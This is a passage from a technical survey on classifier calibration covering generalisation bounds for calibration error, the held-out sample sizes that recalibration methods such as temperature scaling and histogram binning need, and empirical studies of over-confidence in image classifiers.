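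The margin assumption limits these results to problems with almost no label noise. If the margin stays fixed as n grows, the guaranteed error rate approaches zero, which is impossible when f∗ itself is wrong on 10% of inputs. With noisy labels, the margin must therefore shrink as n grows.

The guarantee can then fail completely when the labels are pure coin flips. For a kernel with values of at most 1, the average product of the labels with a function of norm 1 is typically at most about 1/√n. The margin m cannot be larger than this average, so m^(−2) is at least about n. The required sample size, m^(−2) ε^(−4), is therefore at least about n/ε⁴, which no n can satisfy.

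When the margin assumption holds, good calibration follows from near-perfect accuracy. A model whose average |Y − f(X)| is close to zero predicts almost every label correctly and with near certainty, and its CE is at most that average. Futami and Nitanda call the assumption strong and leave weaker conditions to future work. These results do not cover the cases that matter most for calibration, where the true probabilities are well away from 0 and 1.

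### L2-regularised kernel methods

Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, control the training smCE without assuming a margin. They minimise the training squared loss plus a penalty λ‖f‖², where ‖f‖ is the norm of f in its class. If no function in the class has a norm above 1 and the class contains the corrected version of each of its functions, their theorem gives

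training smCE ≤ √(λ + optimisation error)

The proof applies the earlier argument about structural risk minimisation to the training set, where correcting the predictions adds at most λ to the penalty.

Among the kernels discussed earlier, only the Laplace kernel with one input variable meets the closure condition, which requires the class to contain the corrected versions of its functions. With one variable, the Laplace kernel's functions only need a slope whose square has a finite integral. A correction of limited slope can introduce kinks, but it at most doubles the slope, so the corrected function stays in the class. With three variables, the functions must also have second derivatives, which rules out kinks. The Gaussian kernel's functions are infinitely smooth, so they cannot have kinks either.

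To bound the population smCE, Fujisawa and Futami add a complexity term. The minimiser's norm is at most 1/√λ, because a larger norm would make the penalty alone exceed the loss of predicting 0 everywhere. For a kernel with values of at most 1 and exact minimisation, their bound for one input variable is then

smCE ≤ √λ + 30/√(nλ) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

They describe this bound as having a rate of n^(−1/2), and their bound for kernels without the closure condition as having a rate of n^(−1/4). Both rates assume a fixed λ. But with λ fixed, the bound never falls below √λ, so λ must shrink as n grows. The sum of the first two terms is lowest at λ = 30/√n, where it equals about 11 n^(−1/4). Without closure, the main terms are

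√(λ + 20/√(nλ))

and the best λ gives about 3.7 n^(−1/6). The tuned rates are therefore n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/6):

| Training examples | One-variable Laplace kernel | Kernels without closure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Bringing the bound for the Laplace kernel down to 0.05 would take about 2.3 billion examples.

The assumptions also conflict for the Laplace kernel, because a class that contains its own corrections cannot have a limit on its norm. A correction can double the slope of a prediction curve around a chosen value. Repeating this brings any nonconstant curve closer to a jump, and its norm eventually exceeds any limit.

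We can repair the bound on the training smCE by keeping track of the norm. One correction at most quadruples ‖f‖², so it adds at most 3λ‖f‖² to the penalty, and the same argument gives

training smCE ≤ √(3λ‖f‖² + optimisation error)

At the largest norm that the population bound allows, 1/√λ, the right-hand side is at least 1.7, so the bound is vacuous. If the norm of the fitted function stays bounded as n grows, the n^(−1/4) rate still holds with a different constant, but the proofs don't establish that the norm stays bounded. The proof for kernels without closure also treats the penalty as at most λ, so it is incomplete in the same way.

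Fujisawa and Futami's simulations with one input variable agree with the general picture. With the sample size fixed, the smCE of the squared-loss method is lowest at an intermediate λ, because a small λ lets the model fit noise and a large λ prevents it from fitting the true probabilities. With log loss, a very large λ brings the smCE back towards zero, because the model then predicts the overall frequency of the event for every input. The bound grows with √λ, so it does not capture this decrease.

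### Binned ECE on test data

Binned ECE needs a separate analysis, because the functions that pick out bins jump at the edges and have no limited slope. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, first bound its error on a test set of n examples. If the frequency of the event changes by at most L times the change in the prediction, then for B bins of equal width,

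expected | CE − binned ECE | ≤ (1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n)

The first term is the error that binning hides, and the second is sampling noise. The noise term grows only as √B because the proof treats all the bins together. A sum of B absolute values equals the largest of 2^B signed sums, one for each choice of signs, and making the bound hold for all of them at once adds only ln(2^B) = B ln 2 under the square root. Bounding each bin separately and adding the results would give a noise term of order B/√n.

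For L = 1 and n = 50,000, the bound is smallest at about B = 83 bins, where it is 0.072. With the best B for each n, the bound falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it requires eight times as many examples.

Futami and Fujisawa consider this rate tight because no method can estimate a function of limited slope faster than n^(−1/3). But that limit applies to estimating the event frequency at every prediction, whereas CE is a single number. Under a similar smoothness assumption, T-Cal can detect smaller calibration errors, of order n^(−2/5). The limit therefore does not rule out a better estimator of CE, though it does explain why binning converges slowly.

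### Information about the training set

Uniform convergence gives the same bound for every training method that uses a given model class, even if one method memorises the labels and another does not. Futami and Fujisawa instead measure how strongly the trained model depends on its training set.

Take n pairs of examples, and flip a fair coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set and which into the test set. Train the model and compute the absolute difference between its binned ECE on the two sets. Let I be the mutual information between this difference and the coin flips, given the 2n examples. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero if they are independent. The result is

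expected | test ECE − training ECE | ≤ √(8(I + B ln 2) / n)

Even if I is zero, the bound is 0.041 for 15 bins and n = 50,000, because the training and test sets differ by chance.

For smooth models with d parameters, Futami and Fujisawa cite a classical result in which the information between the parameters and the data grows as (d/2) ln n. This is an upper limit on I. With d = 100, n = 10,000 and 15 bins, substituting the leading term gives a bound of 0.61. They also give a version of the bound based on covering numbers. If a network has at least as many parameters as training examples, the complexity term in that version exceeds √8, or about 2.8, even with a single bin.

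Their numerical results look much better. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish 4s from 9s in the MNIST handwritten digits, and a pretrained ResNet-50 to recognise dogs in CIFAR-10. They then recalibrated each network by replacing its predictions in each bin with the event frequency among the training examples there. For these recalibrated networks, a closely related bound gave:

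| Task | Training examples | Measured ECE gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4,000 | 0.006 | 0.144 |
| CIFAR-10, dog or not | 20,000 | 0.020 | 0.087 |

Both bounds are well below 1, which is unusual for deep networks, but the estimated information contributes essentially nothing to them, so they reflect only the number of bins and the sample size. With zero information, the formula gives √(8B ln 2 / n), which is 0.144 for MNIST (15 bins) and 0.087 for CIFAR-10 (27 bins), almost exactly the reported values.

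The information was probably not so small. The estimates used 10 sets of coin flips per data sample for MNIST and 5 for CIFAR-10, which is very few for detecting a dependence on thousands of coins. Also, if training is deterministic and each assignment of the coins produces a slightly different ECE gap, the exact value of the gap determines every coin. I is then n ln 2, and the bound is above 2.3. Random training reduces the information, but so few runs are not enough to measure by how much.

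### PAC-Bayes and stability bounds

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average performance of models drawn at random from a distribution over the parameters. We choose one distribution, the prior, before seeing the training data, and another, the posterior, afterwards. The cost of fitting the data is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL between them. Fujisawa and Futami (2024), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification*, apply this theory to binned ECE. At the best value of a free parameter in their theorem, which we should strictly choose in advance, the average gap between the training ECE and the expected test ECE is at most

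4 √((KL + B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n)

With 15 bins, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.065 when the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0, and 0.19 when it is 100. The bound passes 1 at a KL divergence of about 3,100. A single trained network is a posterior concentrated on one point, so its KL divergence from any continuous prior is infinite. To get a finite bound, we must add random noise to the weights, and the guarantee then applies to the noisy networks.

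The same bound holds for top-class calibration with any number of classes, since it depends only on the number of bins. For the whole vector of K probabilities, Fujisawa and Futami's bound on the difference between the true error and its binned training estimate falls only as n^(−1/(K+2)), up to logarithmic factors. With ten classes, halving the bound requires about 4,096 times as many examples.

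In experiments with models recalibrated on 1,000 examples, KL was somewhat correlated with the ECE gap, but the measured gaps were noisy. The theory suits recalibration better than training a whole network, because the correction usually has few parameters and its prior can depend on the original training data.

A third approach starts from stability, meaning that changing one training example hardly affects the distribution of trained models. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows that stable training limits the difference between training and test behaviour for every bounded property of a model. If changing one example changes the probability of any training outcome by at most s, and the sample size n is at least 2/s², then the average difference between training and test binned calibration error is at most 4s divided by the bin width.

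Differentially private training, which adds noise to protect individual records, guarantees this kind of stability, but the calibration bound requires very strong stability. With 15 bins, limiting the difference to 0.1 requires s = 1/600 and at least 720,000 examples. The privacy parameter in the standard definition of differential privacy would then have to be about 0.003. At a parameter of 1, s can be as large as 0.46, which puts the calibration bound far above 1. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of bins, whereas the bounds of Futami and Fujisawa grow only as its square root.

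In late 2026, *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* extended the information-theoretic approach to quantities that depend on a whole data set at once, including multicalibration error. It first compares the population with a fresh sample, for which we can treat the trained model as fixed, and then compares the fresh sample with the training sample. In the first comparison, the bound for multicalibration can use the complexity of the collection of subgroups instead of that of the model class. The second comparison accounts for the model's dependence on the training set.

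### Networks that fit every training label

These bounds help least with networks that predict every training label correctly and with near certainty. Such networks are almost perfectly calibrated on the training set, so the bound on their test calibration error consists almost entirely of the complexity or information term.

The complexity term in a uniform convergence bound cannot be small if the class can fit every labelling of the examples. Such a class has Rademacher complexity 1/2, because for any draw of random signs it contains a model that outputs 1 on the examples with a positive sign and 0 on the rest. At n = 50,000, multiplying 1/2 by (ln 2n)² gives about 66 before the constant, while smCE is at most 1.

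A sharper proof would not solve the problem. Suppose the labels are coin flips and a network memorises them. Its smCE is zero on the training set. On new inputs, it still predicts 0 or 1 for events that happen half the time, so its CE is 0.5 and its smCE is 0.25. A bound that holds for every model in the class must therefore be at least 0.25 in this case, whatever the sample size.

An information-theoretic bound could be smaller for a particular training method, but memorisation raises it too. In the experiment with pairs, a network that fits every training label can misclassify only the test example in a pair, so each mistake reveals how that pair's coin fell. If the test error rate is e, the network's predictions contain at least e·n·ln 2 nats of information about the coins. Bounds that use the information in all the predictions, such as Futami and Fujisawa's bound for recalibration on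 the training data, are therefore at least √(8e ln 2).

At an error rate of 10%, the bound is 0.74, while a network that outputs only 0 and 1 has a calibration error of 0.10. More training data would tighten the bound only if it also reduced the error rate.

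## How much held-out data recalibration needs

Recalibration corrects a miscalibrated network f without retraining it, using n held-out examples to fit a function g of f's predictions. The examples are held out because a network that has memorised its training labels already looks calibrated on them. The ideal g replaces each prediction p with the actual frequency of the event, c(p) = E[Y | f(X) = p]. Since g has only one input and usually few parameters, classical maximum likelihood theory gives useful numbers even when f has millions of parameters.

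### Temperature and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling replaces each logit z with βz, and Platt scaling replaces it with az + b. Both minimise the log loss on the held-out examples. For temperature scaling, this loss is convex in β, so repeatedly halving an interval finds the minimum. Berta and colleagues found this method faster than several widely used implementations, with an equal or lower test loss. If the model classifies every held-out example correctly, the minimum does not exist, as with other separable data. To avoid infinite logits, Berta and colleagues mix the recalibrated probabilities with a uniform distribution of weight 1/(n + 1).

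If a family with k parameters contains the ideal correction c, the recalibrated model has an average excess log loss of about k/(2n) relative to c. The general bound then gives

CE ≤ √(k / (4n))

With 1,000 held-out examples, the bound is 0.016 for temperature scaling and 0.022 for Platt scaling. It is tighter here than for a whole network because an increasing g never maps two different predictions to the same value, so the entire excess loss relative to c is calibration loss.

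If the family does not contain c, some error remains however large n is. The upper bound on CE then becomes √(A/2) plus a term of order √(k/n), where A is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between c and the closest member of the family.

Berta and colleagues give a case where A is zero. Suppose two classes are equally common and have Gaussian inputs with opposite means and the same covariance. The logits of any linear model without an intercept then follow two normal curves, centred at m and −m, with the same variance v. The true log-odds at logit z are the logarithm of the ratio of these curves, (2m/v)z, so temperature scaling with β = 2m/v makes the model perfectly calibrated. If one class is more common, the log-odds also include a constant term, and Platt scaling is needed.

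### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning sorts the held-out examples by prediction and divides them into B bins of equal size. For a new input, it outputs the frequency of the event in the matching bin. These frequencies are also maximum likelihood estimates, with one free probability per bin, so k = B.

Binning needs more data than scaling, but its calibration guarantee holds whatever the shape of c. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved such a guarantee for any fixed division of the inputs into finitely many groups. They also proved that methods with a continuous range of outputs, such as temperature and Platt scaling, cannot have a guarantee that holds for every distribution and tightens to zero as n grows.

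Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, sharpened the result for equal-sized bins. With probability at least 1 − α, the output of every bin is within ε of the actual frequency, where

ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

and ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. The formula applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, to all the bins at once. The difficulty in the proof is that the same examples determine both the bin edges and the frequencies. Gupta and Ramdas show that, given the edges, the examples strictly inside a bin behave like fresh draws from that bin. The method therefore only has to leave out the examples that lie on the edges.

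Suppose we want ten bins, a maximum error of 0.02 and a failure probability of 10%. Then ln(2B/α) = ln 200 = 5.30, and ⌊n/B⌋ − 1 must be at least 5.30/(2 × 0.02²), or about 6,623. Each bin needs 6,624 examples, so the ten bins need n = 66,240 held-out examples.

Much of this cost comes from requiring all ten bins to be accurate at once. If we only need the average CE to be at most 0.02, a bound of √(B/(2n)) from the same paper, for a slightly randomised version of the method, gives 12,500 examples. The classical formula gives about half that:

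| Method | Guarantee | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Average CE ≤ 0.02, if the family contains c (approximate) | 625 |
| Platt scaling | Average CE ≤ 0.02, if the family contains c (approximate) | 1,250 |
| Ten bins | Average CE ≤ 0.02 (approximate) | 6,250 |
| Ten bins | Average CE ≤ 0.02 (theorem) | 12,500 |
| Ten bins | All bins within 0.02, with probability 90% | 66,240 |

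The theorems require more data than is needed in practice, but not vastly more. Gupta and Ramdas prove that 1,500 examples are enough to keep the error on a new input to at most 0.1 with probability 90%, using ten bins. On a credit-default data set, about 500 were enough in practice. An earlier analysis required about 17,500, using separate examples to set the bin edges and to estimate the frequencies within bins.

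Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing function with the lowest loss on the held-out examples. The result is a step function, and the height of each step is the frequency of the event among the examples on it. The fit thus determines the bins, assuming only that c never decreases. If c also has limited slope, classical theory gives a mean squared error of order n^(−2/3). Berta and colleagues suggest isotonic regression for binary models that temperature scaling cannot correct well, but warn that it overfits more easily.

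### Calibration and lost resolution

More bins make each frequency less accurate, while fewer bins give the same output to inputs with different frequencies. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, measure both effects with the mean squared distance between the recalibrated prediction and c. This distance is the sum of a calibration part and a sharpness part, which is the resolution lost by merging predictions. For equal-sized bins, they prove that the sum is at most of order

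B/n + 1/B²

up to logarithmic factors. The B/n term is the variance of the bin frequencies. The 1/B² term assumes that c never decreases and changes by at most order 1/B within a bin.

The two terms balance when B grows as n^(1/3), and their sum is then of order n^(−2/3). The typical error in a probability therefore falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it requires eight times as many examples. Scaling requires only four times as many to halve its error if its family contains c.

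In their simulation, the calibration part grew as B^0.93 and fell as n^(−0.97), while the sharpness part fell as B^(−1.75), all close to the predicted rates. The total changed little near the best B, so B need not be chosen exactly. The simulated classes were Gaussian with equal variances, and the model's logits were a quarter of the true log-odds. Temperature scaling with β = 4 would have corrected them perfectly, so binning added error for flexibility that this problem didn't need.

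*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) combines the two approaches. It fits a scaling function, divides the function's outputs into bins, and replaces each output with the average output in its bin. The outputs in a bin are usually close together, so their average can be estimated much more precisely than the average of the 0-or-1 labels used in histogram binning. To reach a root-mean-square calibration error of ε with B bins, histogram binning needs on the order of B/ε² examples and the combined method needs 1/ε² + B, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 bins and ε = 0.02, these are 250,000 and 2,600, ignoring constants. In experiments with 100 bins, the combined method's calibration error was 35% lower than histogram binning's on CIFAR-10 and about 80% lower on ImageNet.

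The low sample requirement still depends on the scaling family. If the best function in the family has calibration error e, the squared calibration error is guaranteed to be at most 2e² + ε², and more data cannot reduce this bound below 2e².

The remaining error can also be measured when the outputs form a finite set, whereas binning continuous outputs can hide part of their error. Kumar and colleagues applied Platt scaling to an ImageNet classifier using 20,000 images and measured the calibration error on another 25,000. It appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but with finer bins they found it was at least twice as large.

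### Held-out labels that differ from the target

These sample sizes assume that the held-out examples come from the population where the model will be used. If a disease becomes rarer but produces the same symptoms, the correct adjustment adds the same constant to every patient's true log-odds. If its frequency falls from 50% to 10%, the constant is ln(1/9), or −2.20. Sun and colleagues therefore fit the bins on the old population and use the new one only to estimate the event's frequency.

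A simulation of this change had 1,000 examples from the old population and 100 from the new one. The mean squared distance from c was 0.0034 for the combined method, 0.019 for binning on the old examples alone, and 0.051 for binning on the new ones alone.

Collecting more held-out examples does not remove the bias caused by labeling errors. Suppose an annotator labels 10% of true negatives and 80% of true positives as positive. An event that happens 90% of the time then appears to happen 73% of the time, and recalibration would lower a correct prediction of 0.9 to 0.73. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, replace each label A with (A − 0.1)/0.7, whose average matches the true frequency. The corrected labels vary over a wider range, so the Hoeffding bound requires about twice as many examples. In practice the annotators' error rates are unknown,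 so the method estimates them from several annotations of the same inputs, assuming that annotators err independently.

### When temperature scaling fails

A single β can only make all predictions more extreme or all less extreme. If a model is over-confident on some inputs and under-confident on others, temperature scaling may leave most of the error. In the earlier example of two overlapping uniform classes, the best β is exactly 1 although CE is 0.118.

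Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove that temperature scaling can fail for networks that fit every training label. They consider K classes, many of which partly overlap with a few others in input space. In the simplest case, the classes form pairs, and both classes in a pair are equally likely where they overlap. The network gives each training example's label a much larger logit than any other class, and its logits change little nearby. In the overlap, it therefore confidently predicts one class near some training points and the other class near others.

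Let v be the share of a class's inputs that lie in the overlap. Even with the temperature chosen using the true probabilities, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from those probabilities is at least of order

(v − 1/K) ln K

Guessing uniformly among all classes gives a divergence of the same order.

Suppose 100 classes form fully overlapping pairs, and for each input a network gives one class of the correct pair a high logit and the other 99 classes equal low ones. The network is right half the time. The best temperature gives the top class a probability of 0.5, so the top-class calibration error is zero. But it spreads the other 0.5 evenly over 99 classes, so the second class of the pair gets about 0.005 instead of 0.5, and the divergence is ½ ln 99, or 2.30. The theorem therefore shows a failure to calibrate the whole vector of probabilities, not necessarily the reported confidence.

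Chidambaram and Ge prove that a form of Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of examples and their labels, keeps the divergence bounded as K grows. Their experiments on temperature scaling are less convincing. For two nearly identical Gaussian classes, they report a log loss of 4.30 after scaling, yet setting β close to zero would give about 0.693, so their optimiser probably stopped far from the best temperature. Berta and colleagues found that step-size choices in existing implementations sometimes caused poor results.

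### More than two classes

Temperature scaling has one parameter for any number of classes. A general linear transformation of K logits has about K² parameters, which is about 100 for ten classes and a million for a thousand. With n held-out examples, the classical excess log loss for this transformation is K²/(2n), which is small only when n is much larger than K².

Another option is to recalibrate each class separately as a binary problem, but the resulting probabilities may not sum to 1. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *h-calibration* that rescaling them to sum to 1 can undo the calibration, and that many recalibration methods change the model's decisions.

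Binning the whole vector takes exponentially many cells. Bairaktari and Nguyen avoid this by using the weaker error measure described earlier, whose exponent p sets how much the largest errors count. Their algorithm repeatedly finds a group of high-probability cells with a large error in one class, changes the prediction there, and adjusts the other probabilities so they still sum to 1. It merges any two groups that end up with similar predictions.

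Each correction depends on the results of earlier ones, so an obvious implementation would need fresh examples at every step. Bairaktari and Nguyen show that reusing the examples costs only logarithmic factors. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of

2^(2/(p − 1)) / ε^(2p/(p − 1))

examples, apart from logarithmic factors, which include the dependence on K. For ε = 0.1 and no constant factors, this is 100 examples in the limit of large p, 40,000 at p = 2, and 16 million at p = 1.5. The requirement grows without limit as p approaches 1, which corresponds to the ordinary sum of errors. The algorithm also nearly preserves the accuracy of the original model. At p = 2, for example, its squared error rises by at most order ε², up to logarithmic factors.

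### Refine, then calibrate

A few hundred to a few thousand held-out examples can correct uniform over-confidence, so training can concentrate on telling the classes apart. Berta and colleagues' stopping rule, described earlier, is designed for this. It refits the temperature after every pass through the training data and keeps the version of the model with the lowest validation loss after scaling.

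The experiments covered two image networks and three data sets, with ten training runs for each combination and a tenth of the training images held out. Temperature scaling considerably lowered the test log loss of networks stopped in the usual way. Choosing the stopping point by the loss after temperature scaling lowered it further, and more consistently than choosing by validation accuracy. The method also helped in most cases on 65 tabular data sets with at least 10,000 examples, for both boosted trees and neural networks.

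Their theory for regularised logistic regression explains when the gain should be large. If most features are about equally informative, calibration error usually reaches its minimum first, and further training improves refinement while making the model over-confident. If a few features are informative and many are poor, refinement error reaches its minimum first. Using the refinement minimum lowers the predicted log loss by 2% in one example and by up to 25% where the two minima are far apart.

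The validation set is now needed to select the stopping point, fit the temperature and often choose the training settings. Results were noisier on small data sets, where Berta and colleagues suggest using cross-validation or a regularised recalibration method.

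## Image classifiers and the role of the generalisation gap

Recalibration can correct a network's calibration error, but it does not explain the cause. Experiments on image classifiers give the best evidence on the causes, because researchers can vary the network, the amount of data and the length of training separately. In the clearest of these experiments, over-confidence appears once a network has a lower error rate on its training images than on new ones, a difference called the generalisation gap.

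### Over-confident networks in 2017

Bai and colleagues cite a network with 87% average confidence and 72% accuracy. It is a 32-layer Wide ResNet that Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images. Its binned ECE was 15.0%, the same as the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy. The two can only be equal if no bin is under-confident, so over-confidence accounts for essentially all of the calibration error.

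An ECE is easier to interpret next to the test error, because a network that predicts every label with certainty has a CE equal to its error rate. Six of Guo and colleagues' networks came this close to that limit:

| Network | Data | Training images | Test error | ECE | ECE / error | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.74 | 0.8% |
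| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 0.59 | 1.3% |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 28.0% | 15.0% | 0.54 | 2.3% |
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 0.11 | 2.0% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 1.3 million | 22.3% | 5.5% | 0.25 | 1.9% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | House numbers | 598,388 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.22 | 0.2% |

The CIFAR-10 network's ECE is fairly low, but it is three-quarters of the limit. Among the deep networks, this ratio is much lower for those trained on the two large datasets. This suggests that more data helps, although the tasks also differ.

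Guo and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. On CIFAR-100, adding layers or adding filters to each layer raised the ECE substantially, even where it lowered the test error. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration. Increasing weight decay, a form of L2 penalty, kept improving calibration well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues do not claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration.

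Their training curves suggest a mechanism. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the test error and the test log loss both dropped when the learning rate was cut at epoch 250. After that, the log loss rose while the error fell further, from 29% to 27%, so the network's classifications improved while its probabilities got worse. For the 110-layer ResNet in the table, temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, lowered the test log loss by about 30%, from 1.50 to 1.04.

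*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes the miscalibration of image classifiers to the stage of training when the test loss is rising. Practitioners often continue training through this stage because they care about the error rate.

### Better-calibrated architectures in 2021

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 models from 16 families and found that more accurate networks were not generally worse calibrated. Two of the best-calibrated families were Vision Transformers (ViTs), which treat an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixers, neither of which relies on convolutions, the sliding filters used in a ResNet. On ImageNet, a small ViT had an error of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010, and a larger one had an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017.

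An ECE of 0.010 is about as low as their method could measure. They used 100 bins and 40,000 test images, for which the noise formula with σ = 0.25 gives 0.010 even for a perfectly calibrated model. The number of bins also determined whether more accurate models in the BiT family of ResNets had a higher or lower ECE after temperature scaling.

Minderer and colleagues could not explain the differences between model families by size or pretraining. Larger models within a family were usually more accurate and slightly worse calibrated, but changing the size of a BiT model never made it as good as a ViT in both accuracy and calibration. Pretraining the smallest BiT model on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images before fine-tuning it on ImageNet gave ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after temperature scaling. They suspect that the architecture matters, but they did not isolate its effect.

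### Splitting the test ECE

Carrell and colleagues looked for one quantity behind these scattered factors. They split the test ECE in the same way as the bounds on smCE,

test ECE ≤ training ECE + | test ECE − training ECE |

and call the last term the calibration generalisation gap, or calibration gap for short. They make two empirical claims about networks trained on log loss. The training ECE is close to zero in most settings, and the calibration gap is no larger than the error gap, which is the difference between test and training error. If both hold, a network with a small error gap must be well calibrated on new data.

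Testing the claims required far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so the experiments used CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million synthetic training images. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produced the images, and a large classifier labelled them. In the main experiments, networks learn to tell cars from trucks. One network trains on the same 10,000 images 100 times, and another trains on a million different images once each, so both process the same number of images. Neither uses pretraining or data augmentation (altering the training images to create more variety).

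A ViT trained on the 10,000 reused images went through three stages:

- After about 600 batches, its test error was still above 20%, but its training and test ECE were both below 0.05.
- After about 1,000 batches, it gave most test images a confidence of 0.9 or more. Its test error was still falling, but its test ECE had started to rise.
- After about 4,000 batches, its training error and training ECE were close to zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error.

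The network trained on fresh images kept a test ECE of about 0.05 or less over a wide range of test errors. Carrell and colleagues also trained eight networks to completion on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, and the final test ECE rose almost linearly with final test error. Across ResNets, ViTs, MLP-Mixers and three other kinds of network, the calibration gap stayed below the error gap throughout training. The results were similar with all ten classes and 25,000 images.

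### Which parts have a proof

The inequality that splits the test ECE always holds. Carrell and colleagues note that if training continues forever, the test ECE of a network that fits its training set converges to its test error, for the same reason as in logistic regression on separable data. Their two claims about real networks are observations, which they state informally because they do not know exactly when the claims hold.

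The small calibration gap of the network trained on fresh images follows from the training setup, because each batch consists of images the network has never seen and is therefore also a test set before the update. The experiment shows that the ECE itself also stays low, as expected from the post-processing argument when training lowers the population loss.

For reused images, simple arithmetic explains much of the link between the two gaps. Suppose the training ECE is zero, so that average confidence on the training images equals training accuracy. Suppose also that the network is not under-confident at any level on new images. Then

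test ECE = test confidence − test accuracy

= (test confidence − training confidence) + (training accuracy − test accuracy)

where each term is an average. The last bracket is the error gap. The test ECE is therefore no larger than the error gap exactly when the network is, on average, no more confident on new images than on its training images. We would expect this of a network that has fitted its training images, but it is not a theorem.

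The claim about training ECE has a clear exception. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. With several training algorithms, its training ECE started low, rose to a peak and then fell again.

They also prove that the training ECE must become small eventually. Let m be the margin of an example, meaning the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, and let Q be the average of e^(−m) over the training set. Once a network with K classes classifies every training example correctly,

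Q/K ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1)Q

As the margins grow, Q shrinks and the training ECE goes to zero.

Calibration can also differ between training and new data outside classification. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that reconstruct scenes from images and assign a confidence to each pixel. When the researchers trained the confidence output until its loss reached the optimum, it was calibrated on training frames but over-confident on held-out frames.

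### How well the theory fits

The weights grow without limit on separable data, which explains the last stage of training. This is why the test ECE in Carrell and colleagues' experiment ended near the test error, and why Guo and colleagues saw the test log loss rise while the error fell. It also fits Guo and colleagues' result on weight decay, which limits the size of the weights.

Over-confidence that begins before the network has fitted every label must have another cause. The finite-data effect that Bai and colleagues proved for logistic regression is a candidate, because it also produces over-confidence and shrinks as data are added. But we cannot use their d/n formula to predict the size of the effect in a deep network. A ViT has millions of weights, so if d is the number of weights, d/n is above 1 even with a million fresh images, yet the network was well calibrated. Any quantity that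 replaces d for these networks must be much smaller than the number of weights.

The complexity bounds cannot distinguish a calibrated network from a miscalibrated one here. The ViT has the same model class and the same 10,000 training images after 600 batches as after 4,000, so a uniform convergence bound puts the same limit on both calibration gaps, although one gap is tiny and the other is nearly as large as the test error.

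Morosini and colleagues' upper bound, (K − 1)Q, also applies to new data and depends on the particular network, but it is too loose to be useful. Every misclassified image has a margin of zero or less, so its term in the average Q is at least 1. With ten classes and an error rate of 20%, Q is at least 0.2 and the bound on ECE is at least 1.8, although ECE cannot exceed 1.

The test log loss separates the two stages because it rises as over-confidence grows. But measuring it requires held-out data, which we could use to estimate the calibration error directly.

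### Changing the loss or the training images

Several training methods reduce over-confidence by making predictions less extreme. Label smoothing changes the target. Instead of giving the correct class a probability of 1, it takes away a share ε and spreads it evenly over all K classes. If a class has true probability q, the prediction that minimises the expected loss is then

(1 − ε)q + ε/K

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the best prediction for a true probability of 0.9 is 0.81, so a network with unlimited data would be under-confident. With limited data, smoothing may cancel some of the over-confidence, but the right ε depends on how over-confident the network would have been without smoothing.

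Minderer and colleagues tested several strengths of label smoothing on ImageNet. The smoothed networks had the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but the network trained without smoothing had the lowest afterwards. They conclude that smoothing only shifts confidence, as temperature scaling does, but without fitting the size of the shift to data.

Focal loss multiplies each example's log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.95 contributes only 0.0025 of its usual log loss, so raising p further reduces the loss very little. On separable data the logits still grow without limit, but about a third as fast, because the loss at a large margin m falls roughly as e^(−3m) instead of e^(−m).

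Focal loss is not proper. With γ = 2, the prediction that minimises expected loss is about 0.69 when the true probability is 0.9, and about 0.63 when it is 0.8. Like label smoothing, focal loss counters overconfidence with a bias towards underconfidence. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues in which changing the training loss improved calibration before recalibration but not after it.

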